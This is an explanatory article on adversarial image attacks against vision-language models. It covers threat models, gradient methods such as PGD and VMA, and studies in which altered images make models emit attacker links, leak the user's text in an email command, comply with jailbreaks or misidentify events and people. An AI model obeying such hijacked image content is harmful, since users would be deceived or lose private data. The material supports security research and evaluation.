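# Threat models for image attacks on vision-language models: white-box access, unknown user prompts and bounded perturbations

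## How an image attack on a vision-language model is set up

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. A user might ask it what a photograph shows, or which button to press in a screenshot. An attacker who alters the image's pixels beforehand can sometimes make the model give an answer the attacker chose, such as a false caption or a link to a malicious website, while the image still looks ordinary. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, a term for any input designed to make a machine learning system make a mistake.

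Three assumptions determine what a successful attack proves. The first is white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through them. The second is that the attacker does not know the user prompt, the text the user will send with the image. The third is that the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original, changes no pixel value by more than a small fixed amount. Researchers can keep or drop each assumption, so readers need to know which ones held to interpret a success rate.

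### From pixels to the next word

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Files commonly store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. A vision-language model therefore needs a way to turn pixels into vectors of the same kind.

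LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), connects a vision encoder to a language model with just one matrix. The encoder g is ready-made and comes from CLIP, a widely used public family of image models. It turns an image x into a set of feature vectors, Z = g(x). The matrix W then converts each feature vector into one with the same length as a word embedding, H = W·Z. The vectors in H, called visual tokens, join the embeddings of the user prompt in one sequence, which the language model processes as a whole.

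From that sequence the language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the sequence and starts again. For an image x and a prompt q, the probability of a whole answer y with L tokens is a product:

p(y | x, q) = p(y₁ | x, q) × p(y₂ | x, q, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, q, y₁, …, y_(L−1))

The image appears in every factor, so a change to the pixels can affect any word of the answer. In a chat, it can also affect later answers. Schlarmann and Hein (2026) point out in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* that an image usually stays in the model's context for the whole conversation, and they built an attack that takes effect many turns after the user shares the image.

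Newer models are more elaborate but keep the same layout. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches. This produces 4,096 vectors, which are reduced to 256 visual tokens by averaging neighbouring vectors. An attacker can therefore adjust about 2.4 million pixel values to steer 256 tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, and features from three levels of the encoder also feed directly into the first three layers of the language model. The later Qwen3.5 still inserts visual tokens into the text sequence, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Some models, such as OpenFlamingo, instead keep image features out of the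 text sequence and use extra layers inside the language model to attend to them.

In all these designs, the path from pixel to word probability is differentiable, which matters more to an attacker than the exact junction. Calculus can therefore give the effect of a tiny change in any pixel value on the probability of any word. Text can't be adjusted in the same way because there are no small steps between one token and another. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested both text and image attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* The text attacks then available could not reliably make safety-trained chatbots produce toxic output. This was little evidence that the chatbots were robust, since the same attacks also missed adversarial text that the researchers knew to exist. Altered images easily made the vision-language models they tested produce toxic output.

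### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, nobody can test the claim that a vision-language model "resists attack".

The scheme is older than vision-language models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which dates from 2013, applied it to software that detects malicious PDF files. The attacker's goal is to get a malicious file classified as harmless. The attacker either has the trained classifier itself (perfect knowledge) or knows only its type and the features it uses, and trains a substitute on similar data (limited knowledge). The attacker's capability is the maximum distance allowed between the altered file and the original, which the researchers raised to simulate stronger attackers. Much of the later work on images reuses these parts.

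Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* after other researchers had quickly broken a long run of published defences. They argued that honest evaluation requires a threat model. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could swap in a different picture or flip bits in the model's weights. For images, they described the usual limit on the attacker as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, D measures the distance between them and ε is the perturbation budget. An attack that exceeds the budget a defence claims to withstand, or uses a different distance measure, may be worth publishing but does not refute the claim. They also assumed by default that the attacker knows the whole defence, following the rule in cryptography that security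 should not depend on keeping a design secret.

The current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the same headings. It places grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows part of the system, between white-box and black-box attacks. For generative models it adds enabling misuse, a goal it does not list for classifiers, in which the attacker tries to get around the restrictions that an owner has placed on a system.

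A threat model can be precise and still not describe any real attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this criticism of the defence literature in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They observed that most papers gave the attacker a random image and allowed only a tiny perturbation, without asking who would attack under those rules. They set out a range of alternatives. Under the strictest rule, a person must be unable to tell the altered input from the original. Looser rules require only that the content is preserved or that the input does not look suspicious, and the loosest lets the attacker submit anything. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need to meet the strictest rule and found no compelling example. Papers on self-driving cars, for instance, often consider an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign, but that attacker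 could knock the sign over instead.

Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors conceded much of this a year later, and called the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited". They defended it on the grounds that a system that fails against small bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, although a system that passes may still fail elsewhere. A norm-bounded result is therefore much more convincing for an attack than for a defence. An image that works within a tight budget is also available to an attacker with a looser one, so the bound can only make the demonstration of an attack stronger.

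### A planted image, or the user's own

Two kinds of attacker might want to alter an image. The first is a third party who takes no part in the victim's conversation with the model. Schlarmann and Hein (2023) gave an early account of this case in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. A malicious content provider alters an image so that the model will steer users to malicious websites or give them false information, and an honest user passes the image to the model and trusts the reply. In an example from their 2026 paper, the attacker uploads an attractive picture to social media or a stock-photo site, and somebody downloads it and asks a chatbot about it.

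An attacker may want a service to reject harmless requests rather than give false answers. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the attacker spreads ordinary-looking photographs of landscapes and pets that a guard model, a separate model that screens requests for forbidden content, flags as violent or sexual. The service then rejects an innocent user's request. The attacker, perhaps a competitor, wants customers to lose faith in the service.

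All three assumptions matter in the third-party case. The prompt is unknown because attackers have "no control over how benign users interact" with the model (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026). Limiting the perturbation makes sense because a person will look at the picture before sharing it. That person normally never sees the original, so the image only needs to avoid suspicion, which is easier than being indistinguishable from the original. A small perturbation budget is a conservative substitute for this requirement. White-box access means that the attacker has the weights of the model the victim will use, and so must know or guess which model that is.

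The attacker can also be the user, who usually wants a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Carlini and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that this attacker doesn't need stealth. The user isn't trying to deceive an innocent person, so the limit on the perturbation loses its practical purpose. The user also writes the prompt and therefore knows it, but a user who wants one image to work with many different requests faces much the same problem as a third party who doesn't know the prompt.

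The remaining assumption is that the attacker has access to the weights. A user who has the weights has little need of a special image, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing, a method that Vassilev and colleagues list among the known attacks. White-box jailbreak images matter mainly because they may also work on models whose weights are private, and because they can be used to measure how badly safety training can fail. Carlini, Nasr and their co-authors used adversarial examples mainly for the second purpose, to find the worst case, and said that for the most part they had no particular practical attacker in mind.

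### The problem the attacker solves

Both situations lead to the same mathematical problem. Let x be the original image and x′ the altered one. Let Q be the set of prompts for which the attacker computes the attack, and let target(q) be the answer the attacker wants to prompt q. The attacker looks for

the x′ that minimises Σ_(q in Q) Loss( M(x′, q), target(q) )

subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.

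M is the model, and the loss measures how far its output is from the target. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer. Suppose the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each computed with the earlier target tokens already in place. The product is 0.36, so the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. If the attacker raises all three probabilities to 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.03. Because the earlier target tokens are supplied, the attacker can score the entire answer at once instead of waiting for the model to generate it. If every target token is the most probable one at its position, a model that always picks the most probable token will generate the target exactly.

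With white-box access, the attacker has the weights of M and can compute the gradient of the sum with respect to x′ by backpropagating through the language model, the projection and the vision encoder to the pixels. The attacker then usually lowers the sum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a series of small gradient steps and moves the image back into the permitted set after each one. An attacker without the weights has the same problem to solve but cannot compute this gradient, and has to estimate it or use one from another model.

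The unknown prompt enters the formula through Q, the set of prompts in the sum. If Q holds a single prompt, the attacker is assuming that the user will send exactly that text. Schlarmann and Hein's 2023 targeted attack on OpenFlamingo has this form, with one fixed captioning prompt and one target sentence. If Q is larger, a single image x′ has to work for every prompt in it. The formula doesn't guarantee that x′ will work for prompts outside Q, and the victim's actual question will probably be one of those. An attacker who doesn't know the question therefore needs the image to transfer to other prompts, and can only check this by testing it on held-out prompts that weren't used to compute it. Work on image classifiers offered little guidance here, because a classifier receives only an image, so its attacker already has the complete input.

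The first constraint limits the perturbation by allowing no pixel value to change by more than ε. The second only keeps x′ a valid image, since no screen can show a colour brighter than its maximum. If the attacker has no perturbation limit, only the second constraint applies.

Untargeted attacks don't fit this form because they have no target(q). They instead make the correct answer as improbable as possible. This is a much easier task, and the success rate of one kind of attack is a poor guide to the success rate of the other.

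### The Image Hijacks study

Bailey, Ong and colleagues set up almost exactly this problem in *Image Hijacks* (2024, first released in 2023) and varied its parts one by one. Their main target was a version of LLaVA that joins a CLIP encoder to Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. They chose it partly because the language model had been safety-trained with human feedback, so a jailbreak would have to overcome that training.

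They assume the attacker can compute gradients through the model with respect to the image. They vary how much of the image the attacker can change. Some images have no limit, and others must stay within a budget ε of a chosen starting image, as they would if the attacker had to trick a person into passing the picture on. In further tests the attacker controls only a square patch, much like someone who controls one picture on a web page that an assistant views as a screenshot. The attacker's goal is a behaviour, defined as a function from the user's text to the output the attacker wants. The altered image should make the model match that function over a set of possible texts. Their method, Behaviour Matching, uses the sum over Q given above as its objective.

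The motivating case is a personal assistant that holds private data, meets untrusted images and can act for its user, for example by sending email. Anyone who controls the text such an assistant produces also controls its actions. The researchers chose four behaviours with this in mind:

- In the specific string attack, the model answers every prompt with the same sentence, which directs the user to a website. The target is a constant.
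- In the leak context attack, the model repeats the user's own text inside a command that would email it to the attacker. The target now changes with every prompt, and the command has to be correctly formed to work.
- The jailbreak attack makes the model comply with requests that it would normally refuse. Here the user is the attacker, and the researchers consider the version without a pixel limit the most relevant, though they test limited versions too.
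- In the disinformation attack, the model answers as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, including when a question touches on the tower's location only indirectly.

The last behaviour needed a different kind of target, because writing a suitable false answer to every possible question would be very hard. Bailey and colleagues instead put a written instruction about the tower's new location in front of each question, recorded the probabilities the model then gave each token, and used those as the target for the image.

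White-box access is the strongest of their assumptions, and they give two reasons for accepting it. First, many applications run on open models, whose weights anyone can download. For those applications, the assumption is realistic if the attacker knows which model is in use. Second, they argue that weaknesses in open models suggest similar weaknesses in closed ones. They did not attack closed models, so this second reason is a conjecture that needs separate evidence.

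## White-box access: using the model's own gradients

With white-box access, the attacker improves the image in small steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Published attacks take from a few dozen to tens of thousands of steps.

### Scoring the target answer

For a target answer with tokens y₁ to y_L, the cross-entropy loss splits into one term for each token:

Loss(x′, q) = − Σ_(t = 1 to L) ln p(y_t | x′, q, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

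The earlier tokens in this formula always come from the target, even when the model would have written different ones. Developers also use this technique, called teacher forcing, to train language models.

The attacker could instead let the model generate its own answer and differentiate through that. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attention Hijacking* why attackers avoid this. The model generates tokens one after another, so the work can't run in parallel, and the gradient has to pass back through the whole chain. Picking a token is also a discrete choice that a tiny change to the pixels usually doesn't alter, so the gradient through it is zero. With teacher forcing, one forward pass gives all L probabilities, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel value.

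This shortcut does not match real use. When a victim uploads the image, nobody supplies the target tokens, so the model continues from its own output. If its third token is wrong, it generates the fourth in a context the attacker never optimised for.

A lower loss therefore doesn't always mean a better attack. Suppose the target has 20 tokens. Image A gives each of them a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 2.1. Image B gives 19 of them a probability of 0.99 and the last one 0.4, while a wrong token in that position has 0.5. Its loss is about 1.1. A model that always picks the most probable token will write the full target for image A but make a mistake for image B. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, image B does better, producing the full target about 33% of the time against 12% for image A. For this reason, researchers measure success by letting the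 model generate text. In their exact-string attack, Bailey and colleagues also used generated text to select among versions of an image, keeping the one that succeeded most often on 100 validation prompts.

The target may also be only a stand-in for what the attacker wants. For jailbreaks, Bailey and colleagues trained images to make the model produce an opening sentence that agrees to the request, and relied on the model to continue. Images with no limit on pixel changes succeeded in 64% of trials, compared with 92% for images with changes limited to 8/255. The researchers suspected that the less restricted images had overfitted to the opening sentence, so the model produced it without then answering the request.

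### Moving the pixels

In its usual form for a limit on each pixel value, projected gradient descent (PGD) updates the image like this:

x^(k+1) = clip( x^(k) − α · sign(g^(k)), x − ε, x + ε )

Here x^(k) is the image after k steps, g^(k) is the gradient of the loss at that image, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient value, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. The clip function is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. A second clip keeps all values between 0 and 1.

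If a pixel value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. If the loss falls as the pixel gets brighter, the gradient is negative, so subtracting its sign raises the value by 2 at each step, and it reaches 108 after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 110, but projection returns it to 108, where it stays as long as the gradient keeps the same sign. If changes elsewhere in the image later reverse the sign, the next step lowers the value to 106.

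Using only the sign of the gradient suits a limit on how far each pixel value can move. For small changes δ, the loss changes by roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ. If each δᵢ can be at most α in size, this sum is lowest when every pixel value moves by the full α against its own gradient, which lowers the loss by about α · Σ|gᵢ|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so if each of them lowers the loss by one hundred-thousandth, a single step lowers it by about 1.5. The estimate only holds close to the current image, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient after each step.

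Late in an attack, fixed steps can overshoot the best pixel values. With steps of 2, a pixel value whose best setting is 105 will jump between 104 and 106. Wang, Liu and colleagues saw whole attacks alternate between success and failure in this way, so they made the steps smaller as the attack went on. When they removed this schedule from their attack on InternVL-2.5, an open model, success on the original question fell from 100% to 90%.

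Bailey and colleagues used the gradient's size as well as its sign. Because their training set had 52,000 instructions, they trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the sum over prompts from a small batch at each step. The exact-string images took up to 12 hours each on one data-centre GPU. That much GPU time is cheap for a research group or a criminal business, but making the image is far more work than typing a sentence.

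An attack may settle on a value of 106.4, which an ordinary 8-bit image file can't hold. Researchers who skip rounding are therefore testing an image that can't be saved in such a file. Bailey and colleagues converted every value to a whole number from 0 to 255 after the optimisation. Rounding to the nearest whole number moves a value by at most half a level, or one sixteenth of an 8/255 budget. It can't push a value past the budget, because the edges of the range (92 and 108 in the example) are whole numbers. The loss of precision matters more when the budget is tight, since a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 options for each pixel value and a budget of 1/255 leaves three.

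### Why words are harder to optimise

An attacker can also compute a gradient for a word's embedding, but following it leads to a vector that doesn't belong to any word, so a user can't type it.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the leading automated text attack when Bailey and colleagues did their work, uses the gradient only as a guide. It adds a string of tokens to the end of the user's prompt. The attacker uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for each token, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. These trial runs are necessary because a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Improving one token therefore takes many runs of the model, whereas an image attacker can improve 150,000 pixel values after a single backward pass.

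The advantage seems to come from having continuous inputs rather than from anything special about vision. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried optimising the text input as vectors that didn't have to match real words. PGD and the three other methods they tested then produced the exact target in 98% to 100% of trials on the original query. An attacker who can only type cannot submit such vectors, so this is not a practical text attack.

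*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gives two further arguments that images are the weaker point. In its experiments, random noise in an image changed the model's output probabilities more than replacing words with synonyms did. This is weak evidence, because there is no common scale for comparing the size of the two changes. The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that images have a smaller certified radius than text. A certified radius is how far an input can change while a mathematical method still guarantees the same output. The proof covers only the first token of the answer, and a smaller certified radius doesn't establish that a successful attack needs a smaller change.

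### The comparison with GCG

Bailey and colleagues ran GCG on the same LLaVA model they had attacked with images, leaving the image input empty. Both attacks had to work on prompts outside the training set. For the exact-string task, a trial counted as a success only if the model's whole answer matched the target, apart from spaces at either end.

| Input | Exact string | Leak the user's text | Jailbreak |
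|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| GCG text | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |
| Altered image, budget 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |

Part of the gap between 13.5% and 99% on the exact string comes from the scoring. Most answers under the text attack contained the target sentence followed by some wrong tokens, so a user would still have seen the link to the attacker's website. The text attack's failure on the leak task matters more. The model often wrote pieces of the email command but didn't fill it in correctly, so the command would not have worked.

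For jailbreaks, the gap is only ten percentage points, and the text attack beat the images that had no pixel limit. GCG was designed for jailbreaking, which is also an easier target because many different answers count as compliance.

The text attacker may also have had less input to control than the image attacker. Bailey and colleagues gave GCG 32 tokens, which they describe as the number that LLaVA makes from one image. But LLaVA's encoder cuts an image into patches 14 pixels wide, so a 224 by 224 pixel image contains 256 patches. The text attacker had more freedom in choosing content, though, because the added tokens could be obvious nonsense while the image had to stay close to an ordinary picture.

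Testing a single text method on a single model can't establish that text attacks are weaker in general, and Bailey and colleagues say that future text attacks may do much better. Comparisons between attacks also depend on how much computing each attack gets. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) complain in *AttackBench* that researchers typically show each new attack beating its predecessors under different settings and with different numbers of passes through the model, which can unfairly favour one attack. A firmer comparison would give both attacks the same amount of computing and score them by whether the victim sees the harmful content.

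### Controlling every token: VMA

In a NeurIPS paper, Wang, Wang and colleagues introduced the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), which aims to control each token of the answer. They first tried PGD, but reported that it failed to produce exact answers from LLaVA on random pairs of prompts and images. They attributed this to the long chain of probabilities in the loss, which makes it easy for the optimization to get stuck, and to the projection step, which changes the image abruptly. VMA alters both parts of the method.

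To avoid getting stuck, VMA uses the update rule from Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. It keeps running averages of recent gradients (m) and of their squares (v), and takes steps proportional to m/√v. A pixel value therefore moves steadily when its gradient keeps the same sign and hardly moves when the sign keeps flipping.

To avoid projection, VMA optimises a free number z for each pixel value and computes the pixel value from it:

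x′ = low + σ(z) · (high − low)

Here low and high are the edges of the permitted range, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For the pixel value of 100 with a budget of 8, low is 92 and high is 108. A z of 0 gives 100, a z of 2 gives about 106.1, and a z of 4 gives about 107.7. The pixel value can't pass 108 however large z becomes, so the attack doesn't need a projection step.

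For their main analysis, the researchers attacked four open models (LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL) using combinations of 5 prompts, 10 images and 10 target answers. Two of the prompts were unsafe requests, according to the 2025 preprint of the paper. GPT-4o judged whether the target had taken over the answer. The average success rate was about 90%, ranging from 78% to 100% depending on the model and prompt. The attacker knew the prompt in every case, so these rates measure what gradients can achieve with the complete input.

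The researchers then tested the two changes separately on Phi-3. With neither change, the attack succeeded in 71% of trials, after an average of 104 steps. Using only the sigmoid, which removes the projection step, raised the success rate to 79%. Adam's momentum alone helped more, raising it to 88%. With both changes, the attack succeeded in 96% of trials, after an average of 26 steps.

Wang, Liu and colleagues later tested PGD and VMA as baselines for their own attack. They used a budget of 16/255, five target answers and a stricter rule that every character had to match. The table gives success rates on the question used to compute the attack, for image-question pairs from the VLGuard and VQAv2 datasets.

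| Model | PGD, VLGuard | VMA, VLGuard | PGD, VQAv2 | VMA, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69% | 99% | 66% | 92% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 93% | 94% | 92% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27% | 86% | 38% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96% | 98% | 98% | 94% |

VMA did much better than PGD on LLaVA-1.5, but far worse against InternVL-2.5 on VQAv2. PGD still worked in about two thirds of trials on LLaVA-1.5, so it doesn't fail on that family of models in general. The warning from Cinà and colleagues also applies here, since these researchers were comparing VMA with a rival method of their own. White-box attackers can often dictate an exact answer on all four models, and a low success rate for one optimiser may only mean that another would have worked.

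Control over single tokens allows attacks that have little to do with the content of the answer. A model stops writing when it produces a special end token, and VMA can keep that token improbable. In an example from the preprint, LLaVA normally described a picture of a cat on an armchair in 74 tokens and about 4 seconds. With the altered image, it wrote 10,000 tokens, the maximum allowed, and took 15 minutes of computing time that whoever runs the model pays for. At a budget of 8/255, VMA also made each of the four models refuse harmless questions in at least 94% of trials.

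The results on "privacy breaches" need a more cautious reading. In the examples, all four models responded to a portrait with the same biography, word for word, which the attacker had written as the target. An image computed for a fixed target can make a model output what the attacker already knows, but it doesn't extract new information.

Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that long target answers are harder to produce than short ones and that their images transfer poorly between models with different architectures. This poor transfer makes it important to know how often an attacker has the victim model's weights.

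### Is full access a fair assumption?

White-box access is often realistic for products that run on open models, as Bailey and colleagues argue, and the company can't take this access away later. Many companies also start from somebody else's model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and 48.1% said that they fine-tune third-party models. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so if the starting model is public, the attacker has a closely related model rather than the target itself.

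White-box testing is also useful when the weights are private, because developers want to know how badly a model can fail and a test with a weak attacker can't show this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner demonstrated the problem for image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Some defences had stopped standard gradient attacks by making the gradients useless, but adversarial images still existed. The three researchers developed ways around this and broke seven of the nine defences they examined, all of which a leading conference had just accepted. A developer who relies on secret weights runs a similar risk. If the weights leak or the company publishes them, every attack that secrecy had prevented becomes possible at once, whereas a test that assumed full access would still be valid.

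The objection is that most attackers of closed products don't have this access and don't need it. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders could both access the model itself and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. The share was 34.6% for outsiders who could submit inputs, with or without access to the model. These figures count respondents' projects, not users, so a widely used open model counts the same as an obscure internal tool. The survey also dates from the spring and summer of 2023 and covered all kinds of machine learning.

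*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the objection about software that detects intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders have neither the weights of such a system nor a way to query it, and they can't freely alter the measurements it relies on, because those constrain one another. The objection is weaker for vision-language models, because many have public weights and an attacker can alter pixels freely.

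### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of gradient attacks outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company also gave them data from a working detector of phishing websites, which had been unsure about some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller set that the researchers examined by hand, attackers had used old tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

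This is good evidence that attackers use simple tricks and that those tricks work, but it is weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. A victim may never notice an altered image that looks ordinary, and so may never report it. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, so it would have excluded a well-optimised page, which the detector would have misclassified with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in the slides for their 2023 talk, in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

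They attribute the pattern to cost, since an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Researchers seldom measure such costs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at the main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

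Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, also reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods and sometimes better. In one case, a vision-language model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image. The team needed only the ability to send images to the model. They also point out that a product usually surrounds its model with filters, databases and other software, so an attack that works on the model alone may fail on the product.

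Written instructions take less effort than gradients, but they can replace gradients only where they achieve the same thing. Users who want a jailbreak don't need stealth, so they have little reason to use gradients, at least while written instructions still work. Third parties do need stealth, and a command written across a landscape would make many people suspicious. Gradients let them hide the attack in a picture that looks normal. Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues' example, which is a jailbreak, nor the phishing pages show how often anyone plants altered photographs for other people to find.

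## Attacks on models whose weights are not available

An attacker who can't download the victim's model can often download a similar one. The attacker computes the altered image on this surrogate model and then tries it on the target, hoping the attack transfers. Some products run on a fine-tuned version of a public model, which gives the attacker a close surrogate and is known as grey-box access. With other products, outsiders know neither the weights nor the design, and the attacker must rely on public models that may work quite differently. An attacker with no useful surrogate can only send inputs to the target and learn from its outputs.

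### Fine-tuned versions of a public model

Schlarmann and Hein tested the grey-box case with their attack on long conversations. They computed images on Qwen3-VL to make it recommend GameStop shares when the user asked which stock to buy. They gave the same images to two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL: SEA-LION, adapted to Southeast Asian languages, and QoQ-Med3, adapted to medicine. A trial counted as a success if the model recommended the stock when asked and didn't mention it earlier. With a budget of 8/255 and no further optimisation, the images succeeded about as often on the two fine-tuned models as on Qwen3-VL. The test covered one target message and 20 photographs of landmarks.

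Fine-tuning often leaves a model's internal vectors almost unchanged, which may explain this result. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama 3 language model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. The cosine similarity between the models' internal vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) was above 0.9 for every pair of related models and below 0.05 for models from different developers. The researchers also computed jailbreaks made of free vectors, which they placed in front of the user's request. Many worked as well on the related models as on the model they were computed for, but they mostly failed on unrelated models.

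An image attack doesn't always transfer well between models with a shared origin. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried the image on later versions of the same model. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The score was about 87.5% for the attacked version but only about 40% after three passes, compared with 30% without an attack. In another test, on models that started from identical parts but had extra training data, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

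Attacks built on a public model worked on fine-tuned versions in two cases, so a company that fine-tunes such a model can't count on fine-tuning to stop them. Two cases don't show that the attacks will work on every fine-tuned version, and the attacks did not transfer at all in tests where the two models' connectors, which link the vision encoder to the language model, were trained differently.

### Matching embeddings

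Without a relative of the target, an attacker can drop the language model from the calculation and work only with public vision encoders. CLIP's developers trained it on pairs of images and captions, so that an image and a matching caption get similar vectors. The attacker picks a target, such as a photograph of a different person, and alters the original image until its vector is close to the target's:

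maximise Σ_(f in E) cos( f(x′), f(target) )

under the same limit ε on each pixel value as before.

E is a set of public encoders, and cos is the cosine similarity. Because CLIP gives images and text comparable vectors, the target can also be a phrase. The formula contains no user prompt or target answer. If the victim's encoder organises images similarly to the encoders in E, its language model receives visual tokens that describe the target. The model then answers the user's question as if the target were in the picture, so the attacker controls the answer's subject but not its wording.

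Optimizing an image against several encoders makes the attack less likely to exploit a quirk of one of them. Suppose an image starts with a similarity of 0.2 to the target in each of three encoders. One perturbation raises this to 0.9 in a single encoder, for a total of 1.3. Another raises it to 0.6 in all three, for a total of 1.8. Maximizing the total favors the second perturbation, which is also more likely to work on a fourth encoder.

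In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on images with almost no content, such as the average of a whole dataset, and added them to real photographs. The perturbations still worked on the surrogate, a CLIP model, and they worked better on another CLIP model than on two models of a different design. Part of the attack's gradient must therefore reflect the surrogate rather than the picture. Yu and colleagues estimated this part with a second gradient, r, computed using near-empty images. Where the main gradient g points partly in the same direction as r, they subtracted the shared part, (g·r/‖r‖²)·r. Their attack is untargeted and also changes a word of the text, so its success rates aren't comparable with those of targeted image attacks.

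### The Laundering study

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tried embedding matching on production models from six companies. They did not know the targets' weights, architectures or system prompts. They computed each image on a set of public CLIP encoders with standard PGD, using 15,000 steps and usually a budget of 8/255. During optimisation they applied random transformations to the image, a common way to improve transfer. These techniques are about a decade old, and the researchers chose them to find out how much an unsophisticated attacker could do.

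The "authority" in the title refers to the trust that people place in an assistant's answers. In these attacks, the model behaves as it was trained to but misreads the image, and the user may believe its answer.

In one experiment, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, using the phrase "fake news" as the target. They asked each model five times whether each image was authentic, and counted a success when the model identified the event as fake. In another experiment, they took photographs of ten celebrities and altered each one to match each of the other nine, producing 90 images. They then asked the models who was in each picture.

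| Model | Event called fake | Named the target person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |

The Gemini row combines results from Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the events and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the celebrities. The researchers left GPT 5.4 and Claude out of the second experiment because both refuse to identify people in photographs.

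Each percentage for the events comes from 40 answers about the same eight images, so small differences between models mean little. Seven of the eight images fooled every model at least once, so the overall result doesn't depend on one unusual photograph. Targeted attacks were much harder in the celebrity tests, where Gemini failed to name the real person in 84.4% of cases but named the attacker's choice in only 22.2%. Attacks worked better between people of the same gender, which suggests that they are easier when the original already resembles the target. Lowering the budget to 4/255 reduced targeted success to nearly zero on all four models.

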